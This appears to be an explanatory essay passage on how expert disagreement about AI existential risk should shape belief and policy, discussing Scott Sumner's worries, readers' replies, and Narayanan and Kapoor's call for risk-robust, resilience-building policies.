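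The economist Scott Sumner saw expert disagreement about AI as a reason to worry. Writing for Econlib in March 2017, he noted that journalists could list many very clever people who feared AI and many who did not. Experts in his own field were similarly divided over the minimum wage, and he knew this was because economists did not have the answer. If the same was true of a possible threat to human existence, he was "very worried". He was not reassured that people who worked in AI were calm, since he would expect them to be calm even if there were hidden dangers.

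One of Sumner's readers pointed out that several of the worried people he had named, including Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates, were not AI researchers. His argument has become stronger since then, because AI researchers are now clearly divided. Division should make people less certain, but not always more worried. Learning that many informed people put the risk at 5% should raise the estimate of someone who thought it was one in a billion and lower the estimate of someone who was sure of doom. When doctors disagree about whether a mole is cancerous, the patient has it tested without assuming the worst.

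Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that are compatible with a wide range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They kept this position in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which repeats that such estimates have no sound foundation and favours making society more resilient over trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands. One reader of their earlier article objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor cannot be confident that restricting AI development would increase it. The reader added that a policy compatible with the whole range of estimates must also work if the risk is high.
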